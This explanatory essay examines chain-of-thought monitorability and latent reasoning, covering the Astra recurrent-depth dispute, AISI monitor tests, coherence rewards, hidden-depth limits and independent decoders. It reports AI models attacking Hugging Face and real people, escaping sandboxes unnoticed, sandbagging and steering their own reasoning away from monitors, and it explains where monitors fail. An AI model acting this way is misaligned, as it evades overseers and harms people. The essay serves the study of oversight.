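
*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they have been bad at keeping information out of that text, even when told to. Latent reasoning reduces the need to write, because a model can continue a long calculation by passing vectors to itself.

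In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call chain-of-thought monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity. They accept that it will miss some misbehaviour and want it used alongside other safety methods. They also ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper had around forty authors, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. TNW reports that they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release it.

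Written reasoning also helps investigators after something goes wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*).

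But a model's written reasoning can be a bad guide to what it will do. During an AISI security test the same month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Investigators who believed the written reasoning could have concluded that the attack was an honest mistake.

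### What actions alone leave out

A monitor can still see what a latent-reasoning model does, such as the files it changes and the commands it runs. OpenAI's safety report for its Astra model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without any reasoning text. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to spot because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to.

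AISI tested a monitor that sees only actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The figures here come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

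AISI also measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that when AISI first tested Astra in September, it cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Still, the result suggests that a model can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down, even if it isn't a latent-reasoning model like Coconut.

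### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped layers, in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried most that developers would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in latent space. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was also alarmed.

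Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, replied within hours. He wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could do little in a single step. If Astra is at most twice as deep, it probably still has to write down much of its reasoning. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but warned of a race to the bottom and urged him to organise an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

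Two days after the report, OpenAI released Astra and confirmed it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. It also had much more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with odd instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

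People disagree about the cause. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the increase in control, which grew during reinforcement learning and tracked the model's ability to work without writing. In a later essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki blamed a combination of factors: models now mix reasoning with tool use and conversation, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and learn more in pretraining. *Astra is hard to monitor* counters that the decline is too steep for general progress alone to explain. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, notes that looping does not itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model could also need fewer written steps.

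Pachocki's factor of two could let a model do much longer tasks without written reasoning. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do this way, so doubling the layers would multiply it by about six. The essay says the estimate is uncertain and that loops probably help less than new layers. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a test in which Astra's limit without written reasoning was about seven times GPT-4's and four times Sol's. Depth could explain much of the change since GPT-4, but so could three years of other improvements. OpenAI could help settle this by training otherwise similar models with different numbers of loops and giving them the same tests.

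None of this shows that OpenAI rewarded latent states. Recurrent depth describes how a model computes, and developers can train a looped model just to predict text, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. If OpenAI rewarded Astra for correct answers after such training, the updates would have changed its loops, just as they would change the hidden layers of an ordinary model. Rewarding coherence or scoring each loop would be a separate choice, and the public dispute was not about either.

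### Could coherence rewards keep hidden reasoning readable?

If developers do reward latent states, a coherence reward might seem safer than rewarding only correct answers, because it favours states that decode into steps a person can follow. Training only for correct answers does nothing to keep latent states decodable. SIM-CoT's results offer some support for a coherence reward, since training its latent states to decode into written steps also raised accuracy.

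SIM-CoT compared the decoded steps with a written solution, whereas any orderly text can earn a coherence reward. A model that copied an answer from a hint could earn the full coherence reward if its latent states decoded to a tidy calculation ending in that answer. Because training would have selected the decoded text for looking reasonable, its tidiness would no longer give a monitor evidence of how the model reached the answer.

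This could happen with written reasoning too, but there the model at least has to use the text as its working memory. Decoded text only reports on the vectors, and the model never reads it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* treats text as a readable checkpoint in a computation because the model learned to produce that text by imitating people. Text doesn't count as a readable checkpoint if training backpropagates through it, since small adjustments could then give it a meaning that no human reader shares. Nor does text that developers have trained to encode a model's hidden states.

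The two views predict different results as the coherence score rises:

| Measurement | If the reward keeps reasoning readable | If it only tidies the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results recovered by a decoder not used in training | More | No more, or fewer |
| Shortcuts caught by a monitor reading the decoded steps | More | Fewer |
| Effect of changing a latent state | The answer changes as the decoded step predicts | The answer often stays the same |

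The experiments on coherence rewards covered earlier mostly measured accuracy, so they don't show which of these views is right. One type of OpenAI monitorability test could be adapted to compare them. The tester adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether a monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. For latent reasoning, researchers could run each problem with and without a hint, note where the answer changed, and check whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence from the decoded steps alone.

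OpenAI scores its monitors using g-mean², which multiplies the share of true cases caught by the share of innocent cases correctly passed. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of the hinted answers and passes 90% of the others scores 0.72. If training raised coherence but the monitor then caught only 30% and passed 95%, the score would fall to about 0.29, and the reward would have made oversight worse. If the monitor instead caught 90% and passed 95%, the score would rise to about 0.86.

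The test needs a second model trained from the same starting point with the same task-success reward but no coherence bonus. Otherwise, researchers could blame the bonus for a change that any reinforcement learning would have caused. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitorability of written reasoning. In Astra, however, the model's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning.

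Until someone runs this comparison, the more cautious view seems better supported for existing rewards. ATP-Latent's bonus can give false equations the maximum reward. DLR's codes decoded into relevant steps, but before reinforcement learning its answers hardly depended on them. A reward that checked the arithmetic and also required the answer to depend on the latent states would be more likely to keep the translation faithful to the latent reasoning.

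### Limiting hidden depth

Developers could instead limit how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next. Redwood Research measures this by the longest chain of basic operations that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, the chain's length is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the size of the hidden state and $n$ is the number of tokens in the context. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens has a depth of 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496. Latent steps multiply this figure.

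| System | Approximate hidden depth |
|---|---|
| The 32-layer model, reasoning in text | 2,500 |
| The same model with 6 latent steps | 15,000 |
| The same model with 512 latent steps | 1,280,000 |
| Huginn with 32 loops and a context of 4,096 tokens | 10,700 |

According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. By this measure, six latent steps in a mid-sized model stay within the range of existing models, but the 512-step chains Butt and colleagues used in training far exceed it.

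An auditor could check a depth limit from the design alone, before training starts, which makes it a candidate for the technical standard Kokotajlo asked for. The limit would have to cover the largest number of loops a model can usefully run, because a developer can raise the number after training. Huginn, for example, rarely trained with 64 loops but could use that many in tests. The limit also doesn't show whether a model's written reasoning is honest, and Astra's results suggest that models of similar depth can differ greatly in what they do without writing. Redwood therefore recommends a depth limit alongside direct tests of monitorability.

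### Keeping text between latent stretches

Hybrid models such as those of Zou and colleagues alternate between latent passages and ordinary text, which gives a monitor something to read at regular intervals. Tool calls also have to be in text. The designer could also cap each latent passage at a few steps.

But written text between two latent passages does not necessarily break the hidden chain, because the model can usually still read the vectors from earlier latent passages. Suppose the 32-layer model above takes six latent steps, writes a sentence and takes six more. If the second passage can read the first one's vectors, information can bypass the sentence, and the hidden depth is about 30,000. If the model deletes those vectors after writing the sentence, the depth stays at about 15,000, and the second passage can learn from the first only through the text. This would probably reduce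 accuracy somewhat, and measuring the drop would show how much the model had relied on information it did not write down.

Even then, the sentence might leave out what matters. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares a model to someone plotting a revolution who knows the secret police will read their notebook. The plotter can still use it for train schedules, as long as they don't write down the plot. Similarly, a model might need only a short latent passage to decide on a plan whose written steps all look harmless.

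### Using a decoder that training never touches

The remaining option is to keep the latent states and translate them for the monitor. This is fairly easy in looped models when each loop can produce a word. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* tried it with the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro and found that every loop gave the same word for at least 95% of tokens. A monitor could concentrate on the remaining tokens, where the extra loops changed the word. The commenter cautions that many of these changes only affected the phrasing, and that seeing a word change doesn't explain why it changed. Another commenter, who had worked with Huginn, considered single words much less useful than a connected chain of thought.

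The translation counts as independent evidence only if developers keep the decoder's output out of the reward and don't use it to choose among training runs. Picking the run with the tidiest translations would favour models whose reasoning the decoder mistranslates. Even then, the decoder can go out of date. If reinforcement learning changes how the model represents a multiplication, a decoder trained beforehand may produce nonsense without any concealment by the model.

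Researchers could separate these cases with two decoders. One would be frozen before reinforcement learning, and the other would be trained afterwards on problems with known intermediate results. If only the frozen decoder failed, the model's representation would have drifted but still be readable. If both failed while accuracy stayed high, the model would probably be reaching its answers in a way that neither could decode. Training the second decoder must not change the model, or the model could learn to suit that decoder too.

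Outside auditors would need access to these translations. TNW reports that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model reasons in vectors, these samples could include every question and answer but none of the reasoning in between.
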